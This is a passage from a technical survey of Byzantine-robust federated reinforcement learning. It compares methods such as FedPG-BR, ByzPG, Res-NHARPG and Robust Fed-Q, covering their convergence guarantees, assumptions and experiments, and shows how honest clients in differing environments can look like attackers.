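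The factor ω is needed because the distribution of trajectories changes with the policy. The second term estimates the gradient at θ₀ from trajectories sampled with the policy at θₙ, so the server multiplies it by ω, the trajectory's probability under the policy at θ₀ divided by its probability under the policy at θₙ. The environment's probabilities cancel, leaving a product of ratios of action probabilities, which the server can compute.

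Suppose a policy that chose between two levers with equal probability now picks the left one 60% of the time. A left pull gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and a right pull 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, and the average weight is 1. The weights multiply along a trajectory, so ten left pulls in a row have a weight of 0.16. Over long trajectories the weights can become very uneven, and the convergence proof requires a limit on their variance.

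The server draws the number of steps at random, with an average of B/b, so it collects about B trajectories per round, as many as each client collects.

These trajectories don't correct an attack that has passed the filter. On average, vₙ equals the true gradient at θₙ plus the error in μ, so every step in the round includes that error. FedPG-BR also doesn't use the server's data for filtering. It compares clients only with each other, unlike FLTrust, which compares them with the server's gradient.

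### The convergence theorem

The theorem doesn't promise a good policy. Expected return can have many peaks and flat regions, so the proof shows only that training approaches a point where the true gradient is close to zero. Let θ_out be a policy picked at random from those at the ends of the T rounds, and J* the highest achievable expected return. The theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_{\text{out}})\|^2\le\frac{2\Psi\,[J^*-J(\theta_{\text{start}})]}{T\,B^{1/3}}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{(1-\alpha)^2B}\left(\frac{1}{K}+12\,\alpha^2V\right)$$

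The term with T comes from unfinished training and shrinks towards zero with more rounds. It is larger if the starting policy is far from the best one, or if the gradient changes sharply as the parameters move. The constant Ψ measures how sharply the gradient changes.

The rest of the bound doesn't depend on T, so more rounds don't reduce it. The 1/K term, or noise term, comes from noise in honest clients' gradients, which averages out over clients and trajectories. The α² term, or Byzantine term, comes from Byzantine gradients that pass the filter. These can shift the average by about 3αr, and the square of that shift is proportional to α²σ²V/B, so the term shrinks with more trajectories per client. A corrected proof in the paper's appendix gives a bound 4 times as large, with the same growth rates.

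With ten clients, three of them Byzantine, and 48 trajectories per client, the noise term is 0.034σ² and the Byzantine term is 7.9σ². No matter how long training lasts, the theorem as stated guarantees only that the typical length of the gradient is below about 2.8σ, which is a weak bound. With 48,000 trajectories per client, the Byzantine term falls to 0.013σ².

To bring the expected squared gradient below a target ε, each client needs a number of trajectories of order

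$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{K^{2/3}}+\alpha^{4/3}\right)$$

This follows from the theorem. The number of rounds must grow as 1/(εB^{1/3}), and each client's total is the number of rounds times B. The noise term requires B to be about 1/(εK), which gives the first part of the sum, and the Byzantine term requires B to be about α²/ε, which gives the second.

For a single honest client, the number of trajectories needed grows as 1/ε^{5/3}, compared with 1/ε² for REINFORCE. If ε is 0.01 and constants are ignored, that is about 2,150 trajectories instead of 10,000. With ten honest clients, each needs 22% as many trajectories as it would by itself, so the group collects 2.2 times as many as one client would alone.

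Byzantine clients limit this benefit. If 30% of the clients are Byzantine, the second part of the sum contributes 0.20/ε^{5/3} however many clients join. Ten clients then need about 0.42/ε^{5/3} trajectories each, and adding more clients can at most roughly halve that. The Byzantine part matters even more when the theorem's actual constants are included, because the theorem multiplies α² by 12V.

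Fan and colleagues say that Byzantine clients unavoidably increase the number of samples needed, but do not prove it. Alistarh and colleagues proved a lower bound for supervised learning with convex losses, where every local minimum is a global minimum. For these problems, the number of samples each machine needs under any method includes a term of order α²/ε², where ε is how far the loss is from its minimum. Some increase seems likely in reinforcement learning too, but Alistarh and colleagues' result doesn't establish how large it must be.

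### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem needs policies whose action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, as well as the limit on the weights ω. Four other assumptions matter more in practice:

- The server knows σ, and σ is a hard limit that no trajectory exceeds under any policy. A value that is too low makes the server reject honest clients, and one that is too high admits attackers.
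- The server knows an upper limit α on the fraction of Byzantine clients, because it uses this to decide when too few gradients have passed. If it assumes 20% and the true figure is 30%, the seven honest clients out of ten fall short of the required eight. Unless a Byzantine gradient also passes, the server switches to the 2σ radius, which at B = 480 is over four times as wide.
- All clients work in copies of the same environment. The radius allows for noise only, so two honest clients in different buildings could lie more than 2σ apart even with perfect gradients. Fan and colleagues name this as a limitation.
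- The server can gather experience of its own, and about as much of it as a client does.

The assumption about σ is the hardest to check. The theorem's other conditions imply a crude limit. For CartPole, a simple balancing task, this limit is about a million times the largest possible gradient of a single action's log-probability. Fan and colleagues instead had the server estimate σ, and used 0.06 for CartPole. This much smaller value presumably reflects typical errors rather than a limit that no trajectory can exceed.

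*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) later required only a limit on the variance. Other work, including a defence for self-driving vehicles in *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still relies on the hard limit.

### The original experiments

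Fan and colleagues tested FedPG-BR in simulation on CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), LunarLander (landing a spacecraft on a pad) and HalfCheetah. They compared it with GPOMDP and SVRPG, two policy-gradient methods that average all updates without filtering them. GPOMDP is a variant of REINFORCE that credits each reward only to the actions before it, and SVRPG adds variance-reduced server steps much like FedPG-BR's. After each round, they measured the server policy's mean return over ten trajectories. They ran every experiment with ten different random seeds.

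With a single client and no attack, FedPG-BR performed about as well as SVRPG, and both beat GPOMDP. Three honest clients learned clearly faster than one, and ten learned even faster, as the theorem predicts.

The main tests used ten clients, three of them Byzantine, and the attacks described earlier: random vectors, random actions and gradients multiplied by −2.5. As on HalfCheetah, the unfiltered methods failed on CartPole and LunarLander, where random actions and reversed gradients each stopped them from learning at all. On all three tasks, FedPG-BR performed about as well with three Byzantine clients as with ten honest ones.

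A distance filter is well suited to detecting these attacks. Multiplying a gradient by −2.5 puts it 3.5 times its original length from the correct one, while simply reversing it puts it only twice that length away. The scaling does more damage to a plain average but also makes the attack easier to detect. The comparison included no other defence, so it can't show whether FedPG-BR does better than Krum or a median.

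The experiments also departed from the conditions of the theorem. Fan and colleagues set δ to 0.6, over a thousand times the permitted value for HalfCheetah, which made the tight radius smaller. The table gives the radius for the middle of each range of batch sizes:

| Task | Trajectories per client per round | σ | Tight radius with δ = 0.6 | Tight radius with the largest permitted δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
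| CartPole | 12–20 | 0.06 | 1.32σ | 2.20σ |
| LunarLander | 26–38 | 0.07 | 0.94σ | 1.61σ |
| HalfCheetah | 46–50 | 0.9 | 0.76σ | 1.34σ |

With δ = 0.6, the formula guarantees only that all honest clients lie close enough together in at least 40% of rounds, though the true share is probably much higher because the inequality is conservative. On CartPole, most batches were too small to meet the theorem's conditions for any δ. The server also used 4, 8 or 16 trajectories per step, while the theorem assumes one. The good results therefore support using the filter in practice, but they don't test the theorem's guarantee.

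In a harder test, three colluding clients knew the filtering rule. They averaged their own honest gradients to estimate the true gradient, took half the largest distance between any two of those gradients as an estimate σ̄ of σ, and all sent the average plus 3σ̄. FedPG-BR did only slightly worse than with ten honest clients and still clearly beat a single client.

This attack was probably weaker than it sounds. The colluders estimated σ from gradients that each client had already averaged over its whole batch, so σ̄ was much smaller than the error of a single trajectory. A total shift of 3σ̄ would be less than half the tight radius. Fan and colleagues don't specify a direction for the shift. If they added 3σ̄ to every coordinate, the total shift would be about 20 times as long for CartPole's network of roughly 400 parameters, and the filter would probably reject it. Neither shift is chosen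 to point against the true gradient.

Fan and colleagues also tested FedPG-BR against the kind of small-shift attack that defeated MultiKrum on CIFAR-10. With a shift of 0.18 standard deviations, its performance barely changed. The filter probably contributed little to this result, since updates so close to the mean would normally pass it. These updates did little harm because the shift was so small. Fang and colleagues, however, later built updates that seriously damaged training under FedPG-BR.

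## Combining gradients robustly without naming culprits

FedPG-BR uses a cut-off to accept or reject each update, and choosing a good cut-off requires knowing σ. A server can avoid needing a cut-off by replacing the plain average with a statistic that a minority of clients can't move far, so it doesn't have to decide which clients are Byzantine.

### Four robust averages

- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each coordinate separately.
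- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each coordinate and averages the rest, where f is again the number of Byzantine clients the server allows for.
- The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Minimising the total squared distance would give the ordinary mean instead.
- The median-of-means divides the clients into buckets, averages each bucket and takes the median of those averages.

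Suppose five clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −10 for one parameter. The mean is −1.2, which has the wrong sign. The median and the geometric median, which are the same for single numbers, are both 1.0. The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops −10 and 1.1 and gives about 0.97. The buckets (0.9, 1.0), (1.0, 1.1) and (−10) have averages 0.95, 1.05 and −10, so the median-of-means is 0.95. If the last client sent −10,000 instead, only the mean would change among these five aggregates.

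The median of policy gradients can be wrong even when every client is honest, because the noise can be lopsided. In the two-lever task described earlier, a single pull without a baseline gives a gradient estimate of +0.5 with probability 0.3, −0.5 with probability 0.2, and zero otherwise. Over many clients the mean is 0.05, the true gradient, but the median is zero, so the policy would not improve. A trimmed mean that drops 20% of the values at each end gives 0.083. If each client averages over many pulls, the errors become more symmetric and the median approaches 0.05. The median-of-means has a similar effect because it averages gradients from several clients before taking the median.

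### How far a minority can shift the result

Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries*, describe the robustness of a rule by a number λ, which they take from work on supervised learning. If F is the rule's output and x̄ is the mean of the honest updates, then whatever the Byzantine clients send,

$$\|F-\bar{x}\|\le\lambda\max_{i,j\ \text{honest}}\|x_i-x_j\|$$

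In the five-client example, the honest values are at most 0.2 apart and λ = 0.25, so the trimmed mean is at most 0.05 from the honest mean of 1.0. This bound grows with the spread of the honest updates, so attackers can distort a robust average more when gradients are noisy, as they can with a distance filter.

The table gives λ for five rules when the policy has at least 400 parameters, using the formulas that Ganesh and colleagues list. Minimum-diameter averaging picks the K − f updates with the smallest distance between the two furthest apart, and averages them. The Krum entry is for a slight variant of the original rule.

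| Rule | 3 of 10 Byzantine | 30 of 100 Byzantine | 0 of 100 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.3 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 3.8 | 12.0 | 10 |
| Geometric median | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| Krum | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2 |

These are worst-case limits, and typical errors may be much smaller. Minimum-diameter averaging has the best guarantee but can be very slow. It has to check only 120 groups of seven with ten clients, but about 3 × 10²⁵ groups of seventy with a hundred. The trimmed mean is fast to compute. When no attackers are expected (f = 0), it becomes the plain average, so its λ is zero. The two medians and Krum have a positive λ even then, because they average over few clients or none.

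Cao and Lai, in *MMPG*, apply the geometric median directly to policy gradients. MMPG stands for median-based multi-agent policy gradient. In each round, the server takes a step along the geometric median of the clients' gradients. The convergence proof uses the fact that if a share 1 − β of the vectors lies within a distance r of some point, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{2(1-\beta)}{1-2\beta}\,r$$

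of it. This is 3.5r for β = 0.3 and 11r for β = 0.45, so the guarantee covers any Byzantine minority but becomes weak as the minority approaches half.

Cao and Lai tested MMPG on a simulated navigation task with five agents, two of which sent reversed or random gradients. Plain averaging failed, while MMPG earned a higher average reward. The test doesn't quite match the theory, because every honest gradient in the proof estimates the same overall gradient, up to a scale factor, while each agent in the navigation task has its own landmark to reach.

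### ByzPG

Jordan and colleagues combined robust averaging with the kind of server steps that FedPG-BR uses. In their method, ByzPG, the server tosses a biased coin before each step. With probability p it asks every client for a gradient from a large batch of B trajectories and combines the gradients robustly. Otherwise it runs a small batch of b trajectories in its own copy of the environment and uses them to correct its previous estimate:

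$$v_t=\begin{cases}\text{Aggregate}(g_1,\dots,g_K) & \text{with probability } p\\[4pt] v_{t-1}+\dfrac{1}{b}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{b}\big[g(\tau_j\mid\theta_t)-\omega(\tau_j)\,g(\tau_j\mid\theta_{t-1})\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weights ω again account for the change of policy between the two gradients. The clients don't take part in the small steps because, according to Jordan and colleagues' analysis, robustly aggregating such small batches adds error that outweighs the benefit of more data.

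The server can sort the clients into random buckets, average the gradients in each bucket and take the geometric median of the averages. Larger buckets reduce noise, but one Byzantine client corrupts its bucket's average. With buckets of three, a 10% share of Byzantine clients can therefore corrupt 30% of the buckets. Jordan and colleagues limit the bucket size to 1/(2α), rounded down, where α is the share of Byzantine clients, so that corrupted buckets don't form a majority.

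ByzPG's theorem needs only a limit σ² on the variance of a one-trajectory gradient, not FedPG-BR's hard limit, and the server doesn't need to know σ to combine the gradients. After T steps, the policy satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_{\text{out}})\|^2\le\frac{2\Phi_0}{\eta T}+\frac{C\sigma^2}{B}\Big(\alpha+\frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

where Φ₀ depends on the starting policy and C is a constant. The Byzantine part grows with α, compared with α² for FedPG-BR. This is a consequence of the weaker assumption: when only the variance has a limit, an honest client may occasionally send a gradient that is very far off, and attackers can imitate such a gradient.

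To bring the expected squared gradient below ε, each client needs a number of trajectories of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^{3/2}}\left(\frac{1}{K}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{K}}\right)$$

If ε is 0.01 and constants are ignored, a single honest client needs 1,000 trajectories, compared with about 2,150 under FedPG-BR. Ten honest clients need 100 each, which is the same total. If three of the ten are Byzantine, they need about 270 each.

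In the first step, every client must collect a full batch of order (α + 1/K)/ε trajectories. In this example, each client needs at least about 30 trajectories, a minimum that begins to matter in groups of several hundred. The formula omits this step, so it implies that adding clients always helps, even if 30% of them are Byzantine.

### Agreeing without a server

ByzPG relies on a trusted server, which is a single point of failure. Jordan and colleagues' other method, DecByzPG, removes it by having every client do the server's work. Each step runs as follows:

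1. All clients toss the same coin, using random numbers generated from a shared seed, to choose between a large and a small batch.
2. Each client computes a gradient estimate from its own trajectories and sends it to all the others.
3. Each client robustly combines the estimates it has received and updates its own copy of the policy.
4. The clients exchange their new parameters several times to bring the copies back together.

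The last stage is necessary because a Byzantine client can send different vectors to different clients. Without this stage, the honest clients would compute different policies, and the differences could grow with every step.

To agree, each client sends its parameters to all the others, applies minimum-diameter averaging to what it receives, and adopts the result. Each exchange at least halves the largest distance between the honest copies that the guarantee covers, so ten exchanges shrink it by a factor of at least 1,000. The proof also limits how far the average of those copies can drift. The number of exchanges needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of clients, the batch size and the accuracy required. But with K clients, each exchange requires about K² messages, each containing all the policy's parameters.

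This procedure works if fewer than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine. For larger groups, Jordan and colleagues suggest a faster version in which each client averages the parameter vectors closest to its own. This version works only if fewer than a fifth of the clients are Byzantine. With 13 clients, the slower version tolerates three Byzantine clients and the faster one tolerates two.

The theory doesn't show that joining such a group is worthwhile when the Byzantine share α is substantial. The number of trajectories each client needs now includes a term of order α^{3/2}/ε², which doesn't shrink as more clients join. With 13 clients, three of them Byzantine, and ε = 0.01, the full formula gives about 1,700 trajectories per client, ignoring constants. A client using the same method alone would need 1,000.

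Jordan and colleagues ran 13 clients, three of them Byzantine, on CartPole and LunarLander, with ten independent runs per experiment. The Byzantine clients acted at random, sent large random vectors, or chose their gradients so that the average of all 13 was close to zero. In every case DecByzPG performed almost as well as plain averaging did without an attack, and better than one honest client alone. ByzPG gave similar results.

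On CartPole, random actions barely hurt even plain averaging, although Fan and colleagues had found that random actions stopped unfiltered methods from learning. The smaller Byzantine share, 3 of 13 instead of 3 of 10, may explain part of the difference, and the learning algorithms also differed. On LunarLander, random actions broke plain averaging in both sets of experiments.

A hierarchy is another alternative to a single server. *Byzantine-resilient UAV swarm federated reinforcement learning for low-altitude economy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes hierarchical aggregation for drones that learn to coordinate while they fly. The method combines model parameters instead of gradients. The paper reports that simulated swarms stayed resilient under severe attacks in a task where drones round up a target.

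Aggregating in stages can lower the number of attackers a swarm tolerates. Suppose 25 drones form five groups of five, and the swarm takes the median within each group and then the median of the five results. Nine attackers can control the outcome if three of them are in each of three groups. If the swarm took one median over all 25 drones, it would take 13 attackers to control it. A hierarchical method therefore has to prevent attackers from concentrating in a few groups or limit the influence of a group they control.

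### A guarantee about the return

The theorems for FedPG-BR, MMPG and ByzPG guarantee only a small gradient, not a good policy. Ganesh and colleagues prove that their method, Res-NHARPG, approaches the best achievable return. It also needs neither server trajectories nor the weights ω.

Each client keeps a running estimate d_k of the gradient. In round t it updates the estimate as follows and sends it to the server:

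$$d_k\leftarrow\Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)\Big[d_k+H_k(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})\Big]+\frac{1}{t}\,g(\tau_k\mid\theta_t)$$

H_k is the client's estimate of the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. The estimate comes from a trajectory run with a policy chosen at random between the old and the new one. The client needs only the product of H_k and the change in parameters, which it can compute without storing the matrix.

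In effect, d_k averages the gradients from all previous rounds after correcting each for how far the policy has moved since. The error of this average falls roughly as 1/√t. Even though each client runs only two trajectories per round, honest clients' estimates therefore move closer together during training, which leaves attackers less room to distort the combined gradient.

The server combines the estimates with any of the robust rules, then takes a step of preset length in the resulting direction. Attackers can therefore change the step's direction but not its length.

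A long memory also preserves a client's mistakes. If a client's sensor fails for the first 100 rounds and then recovers, the bad gradients still make up half of that client's average at round 200. The proof assumes a fixed set of honest clients, whereas Fan and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues allow the Byzantine clients to change from round to round.

After T rounds, the expected gap to the best return J* satisfies

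$$J^*-\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_T)]\le\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{KT}}+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log (KT)}{T}}\right)$$

The quantity ε_bias measures how well the chosen type of policy can represent a good one. It is zero if the policy can represent any behaviour and usually small for a large network. The other two terms come from noise from honest clients and from Byzantine clients, and both approach zero with more training.

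The Byzantine term depends on the number of clients only through a logarithm and λ. A robust rule's error depends on the largest distance between honest clients' estimates. Earlier work bounded this distance by adding up all the honest clients' errors, which gave a factor of about K. Ganesh and colleagues use the fact that each client's estimate averages many bounded errors, so large deviations are extremely rare and the largest error among many clients is only slightly larger than a typical one.

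For a rule with λ proportional to α, each client needs about (1/K + α²)/ε² trajectories to come within ε of the best achievable return, ignoring logarithms. With a hundred honest clients, each needs 1% as many trajectories as a client working alone. If ten of the hundred are Byzantine, this rises to 2%, and if thirty are, it rises to 10%.

Ganesh and colleagues call this rate optimal for minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean and a related rule that averages the values nearest the median. But the claim rests on Alistarh and colleagues' lower bound for supervised learning, which Ganesh and colleagues believe, but don't prove, also holds for policy gradients. The claim also treats the effect of the number of parameters as a constant. For the trimmed mean, λ keeps growing with the number of clients until there are at least about a quarter as many clients as parameters, so few real systems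 would reach the optimal rate.

The guarantee about the return also depends on the assumption that any small change in the parameters noticeably changes the policy's action probabilities. Ganesh and colleagues cite some simple policies that satisfy this assumption, but many ordinary networks don't. For example, if the last layer has a bias for each action and a softmax converts its scores to probabilities, adding the same number to every bias leaves the probabilities unchanged.

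In their main experiments, Ganesh and colleagues tried six robust rules with five random seeds each. Three of the ten clients were Byzantine and either added random noise to their gradients, flipped the sign or acted at random. On CartPole, all six rules reached the maximum return of 500 within 1,000 trajectories. On InvertedPendulum, another balancing task, only minimum-diameter averaging reached the maximum of 1,000 under every attack. The rules worked less well against random actions than against altered gradients, because random actions affect the gradient only indirectly.

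Ganesh and colleagues also used four harder simulated tasks, but there they tested only minimum-diameter averaging, and only against random noise. When the task was balancing a double pendulum, the best return with minimum-diameter averaging exceeded 9,000, while plain averaging stayed below 500. They didn't compare Res-NHARPG with FedPG-BR.

### Sharing values instead of gradients

Robust averages can also protect Q-learning, in which clients send estimates of the value of actions. For each state s and action a, the table entry Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and then acting as well as possible. It satisfies

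$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where R(s, a) is the expected reward and s′ the next state. If a learner puts any table into the right-hand side, the result is closer to Q\* by at least a factor of γ, so repeating the calculation leads to Q\*. The learner has to estimate the expectation from experience.

In Robust Fed-Q, Maity and Mitra keep the table fixed while the clients gather data. The server sends out its current table. For every state and action, each client samples H next states, averages the right-hand side over them and returns the average. The server combines the clients' values for each entry with the median-of-means and moves its table part of the way towards the combined values.

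In most federated Q-learning methods, clients update their own tables between messages, so the tables diverge. Here, all honest clients estimate the same numbers, and their errors shrink as 1/√H. Each communication round uses a large batch, so the number of rounds grows only as log(KT)/(1 − γ), where T is the number of samples each client takes per entry.

With high probability, the largest error in the final table is at most of order

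$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{T}}\right)$$

ignoring logarithms. Both parts go to zero as T grows, so attackers slow the learning but can't prevent it from reaching the right table.

The proof requires many clients and an α below 1/16. Maity and Mitra tested the method on a small grid world with 10 states, 5 actions and 25,000 samples, where a tenth of the clients added 10,000 to their values. Plain averaging produced large errors, while Robust Fed-Q came close to Q\*, and closer with more clients. But for a problem of this size, the proof requires about 1,300 clients even with no attackers, and the test had at most 1,000. The formula for the number of buckets would have given more buckets than clients.

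Robust Fed-Q also assumes that a client can try any action in any state on demand, which usually requires a simulator. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, drop this requirement. In Robust Async-Fed-Q, each client follows its own policy and averages whatever samples it happens to collect for each entry. The server uses a trimmed mean instead of the median-of-means. The error is now of order

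$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{5/2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{qKT}}+\frac{\alpha\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}}{\sqrt{qT}}\right)$$

where T is the total number of steps per client and q is the lowest probability, over clients and state–action pairs, of visiting a pair at any one step. With 1% of the clients Byzantine, the factor that depends on α is about 0.02, compared with 0.1 for Robust Fed-Q. The proof allows any α below one half. Rarely visited pairs are a bottleneck: in a table with 5,000 entries, q is at most 1/5,000, which multiplies the error by at least 70.

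Some clients may never reach certain states. For each entry, the server can then combine values from only the clients that visit it, provided that most of those clients are honest. If three robots patrol a loading dock and two are Byzantine, the server can't learn the dock's values reliably, no matter how many honest robots work elsewhere.

The analysis first treats a client's samples as independent, although consecutive states of a robot are closely related. Maity and Mitra extend it to dependent samples by using only every τ-th step, with τ large enough for the dependence to fade. This can waste a lot of data. In a test with six states and 8,400 steps per client, the error was 0.02 when clients used every step. With the prescribed τ of 140, only 60 steps per client remained and the error rose to 5.0.

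The main tests used a grid world with 100 states and 50 actions. With 2,000 clients, two Byzantine clients made plain averaging useless, while Robust Async-Fed-Q kept the error around 0.01 with 20 Byzantine clients. Maity and Mitra also tried four attacks with five Byzantine clients, including one that shifted values by one standard deviation and one that chose the most harmful direction for each entry. The error was almost the same under all four attacks.

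On FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent crosses slippery ice, the error fell from 0.21 to 0.10 as the number of clients rose from 1,600 to 4,800, with 0.25% of them Byzantine. In Blackjack, the error stopped falling at about 2,400 clients. In most of these experiments, no more than 1% of clients were Byzantine, so they are much easier in that respect than the policy-gradient tests, where 23% to 40% were.

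### The cost no method can avoid

Maity and Mitra also prove that some error from Byzantine clients is unavoidable. They consider the simplest possible problem, with one state, one action and a normally distributed reward of unknown mean. Each client is Byzantine with probability α, and the server sees all the reward samples, T from each client. For any method of estimating Q\*, there is a mean reward for which, with probability at least 1/4, the error is at least

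$$\frac{c\,\alpha\,\bar{R}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}$$

where R̄ is the standard deviation of the reward and c is a constant.

The proof uses two environments that attackers can make indistinguishable. An honest client's average reward has a standard deviation of R̄/√T. If the mean rewards in the two environments differ by a tenth of this standard deviation, the bell curves of honest averages differ in only about 4% of their area. When 10% of the clients are Byzantine, they can send values that fill in the difference. The server then receives the same distribution in both environments, so its estimate must be wrong in at least one.

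The bound doesn't depend on the number of clients, so recruiting more of them can't remove the error if the Byzantine share stays the same, but collecting more experience from each client can. The bound depends on α and T in the same way as the guarantee for Robust Async-Fed-Q, apart from logarithmic factors, but their dependence on γ differs by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)^{3/2}, or about 32 for γ = 0.9. The bound also doesn't include q, though Maity and Mitra conjecture that it should.

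### Robust averaging compared with exclusion

| Method | Main assumption | What it approaches | Byzantine share tolerated | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedPG-BR | No one-trajectory error exceeds a known σ | A point with zero gradient | Below 1/2 | Every round |
| MMPG | Clients share one objective | A point with zero gradient | Below 1/2 | Every step |
| ByzPG | Limited variance | A point with zero gradient | Below 1/2 | A random share of steps |
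| DecByzPG | Limited variance | A point with zero gradient | Below 1/4 | Every step, with repeated exchanges among all clients |
| Res-NHARPG | Every parameter change affects the policy | The best return | Below 1/2 | Every step |
| Robust Fed-Q | Clients can sample any state and action | The optimal values | Below 1/16 | About log(KT)/(1 − γ) rounds in total |
| Robust Async-Fed-Q | Clients together visit every state and action | The optimal values | Below 1/2 | About log(KT)/(1 − γ) rounds in total |

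The Q-learning methods need the least communication and have the most complete theory, but they store a separate value for every state and action. They are therefore unsuitable for a robot that reads 120 laser distances, since it almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Such a robot needs one of the policy-gradient methods, but nobody has compared FedPG-BR, ByzPG and Res-NHARPG under the same attacks and conditions.

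Robust averaging avoids FedPG-BR's dependence on σ, but most of the rules still need an upper bound on the number of Byzantine clients. This bound determines how many values the trimmed mean drops and how many buckets the median-of-means uses. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians don't need it.

An operator also learns less from a robust average. After each round, FedPG-BR produces a list of rejected clients, which could help an engineer find the robot with the failed wheel motor. A median or trimmed mean keeps the policy learning but produces no such list. Minimum-diameter averaging excludes particular clients, but it always excludes f of them, even when all are honest.

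An operator also can't identify faulty or malicious clients just by counting how often the trimmed mean drops their values. With ten clients and f = 3, it drops six of the ten values for every coordinate. Even if all ten clients are honest and equally noisy, each has about 60% of its values dropped in every round. The operator could instead measure each client's distance from the robust average, but would again have to choose a cut-off for what counts as suspicious.

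## Honest clients that look like attackers

Most guarantees for robust policy gradients assume that honest clients work in copies of the same environment. This assumption fails for robots in different buildings or for hospitals with different patients, and a server that compares their gradients may mistake an honest client for an attacker.

### Why honest gradients disagree

*FedKL* (Xie and Song, 2022) traces the differences between clients to two sources. Clients may start in different states, like two identical cars that join a road at different entrances. Their environments may also respond differently to the same action, through the next state or the reward, like two different cars that join at the same entrance. A client's gradient depends on how often it visits each state and on how much better each action is there than the policy's average choice. Different starting states change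 only how often the client visits each state, while different responses also change how much better each action is.

Different starting states alone can make honest gradients perpendicular. Suppose a policy has one parameter for each of two rooms, which sets the probability of turning left there. In both rooms, a left turn earns 2 and a right turn loses 2. When both turns are equally likely, a client that works only in room 1 has the gradient (1, 0), and a client that works only in room 2 has (0, 1). The cosine between these gradients is zero, although the clients' interests don't conflict.

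Honest clients can have opposite gradients if their environments give different rewards. *CAESAR* (Mak, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes two environments with the same states and actions, where one gives +1 for the first action and −1 for the second, and the other does the reverse. The paper uses this example to show that averaging two perfect Q-learning tables can give zero for every action, which is useless to both clients. With policy gradients, each client's gradient would look like the other's with the sign flipped.

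Exploration also makes honest clients differ. Maity and Mitra note that the number of times a client tries each action in each state is random. In the basic version of Robust Async-Fed-Q, a client that hasn't tried an action in some state during a round reports a value of zero for that state and action. The theorem therefore requires rounds long enough for every client to try every action in every state.

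Honest clients' gradients can also disagree more as training progresses. Suppose two clients' gradients share a part of length 1, such as learning to drive forwards, and each has a building-specific part of length 0.2, such as which way to turn at the door. If the building-specific parts are opposite to each other and perpendicular to the shared part, the cosine between the gradients is 0.92. Once the robots drive well, the shared part may have shrunk to 0.1 while the building-specific parts are still 0.2, which would lower the cosine to −0.6.

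If clients train locally between messages, their policies also specialise. For example, a robot that has learned to turn left mostly gathers experience of what is on the left. Xie and Song prove that local training can still help the shared objective if each client is penalised for moving its action probabilities too far from the shared policy's. The penalty should keep honest updates closer together, but a malicious client can ignore it.

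### When most clients never reach the reward

Suppose ten honest clients receive a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, and six of them never reach it. *Asynchronous Policy Gradient Aggregation for Efficient Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Tyurin, Spiridonov and Rudenko, 2025) uses a REINFORCE-style formula that multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by the rewards that follow it. Without a baseline, the six unsuccessful clients send a gradient of zero. For simplicity, assume the other four all send the same gradient g.

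The plain average is 0.4g, which is a useful step. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median are both zero, because more than half of the gradients are zero. Krum also picks zero, since each unsuccessful client has five identical neighbours. A trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values in each coordinate gives 0.25g if the four successful clients agree, but it gives zero in any coordinate where one of them has the opposite sign to the other three.

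Larger batches help if success is rare but possible. If each trajectory has a 1% chance of reaching the goal, about 62% of clients never reach it in 48 trajectories, but fewer than 1% never reach it in 480. Larger batches don't help if six clients work in buildings where the current policy has practically no chance of reaching the goal.

A distance filter can even reject the successful clients. Suppose these four reach the goal in half their runs, and each success contributes the same vector of length 1. Their gradients then have a length of about 0.5, and σ is 0.5. With 48 trajectories per client, FedPG-BR's tight radius is about 0.67, so all ten gradients pass. With 480 trajectories, the radius is about 0.23. The reference vector is zero, so the four successful clients' gradients fall outside the radius and the filter rejects them. The radius shrinks with more trajectories because it allows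 only for noise, but the difference between the buildings stays the same.

The server's next step depends on α, the fraction of Byzantine clients it allows for. If α is 40%, six gradients are enough, and the policy doesn't change. If α is 30%, the server needs seven, so it falls back to a radius of 2σ = 1 and accepts all ten.

Loosening the threshold can also admit malicious gradients. When the reference vector is zero, the filter tests only a gradient's length, so any radius that admits g also admits −g. If a server estimates σ from its own runs and none of them reaches the goal, the filter is instead too strict, because the estimate is zero and only identical gradients pass.

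Baselines help only a little. If each client subtracts its own average return, the six unsuccessful clients still send zero. If they instead subtract a shared baseline of 0.2, the average return over all ten clients, their failed runs produce nonzero gradients. But for a client with practically no chance of success, these gradients are noise with an average of zero, so the median stays near zero. Rewarding progress towards the goal, as Tun and colleagues did with their robots, helps more because even failed runs then carry information.

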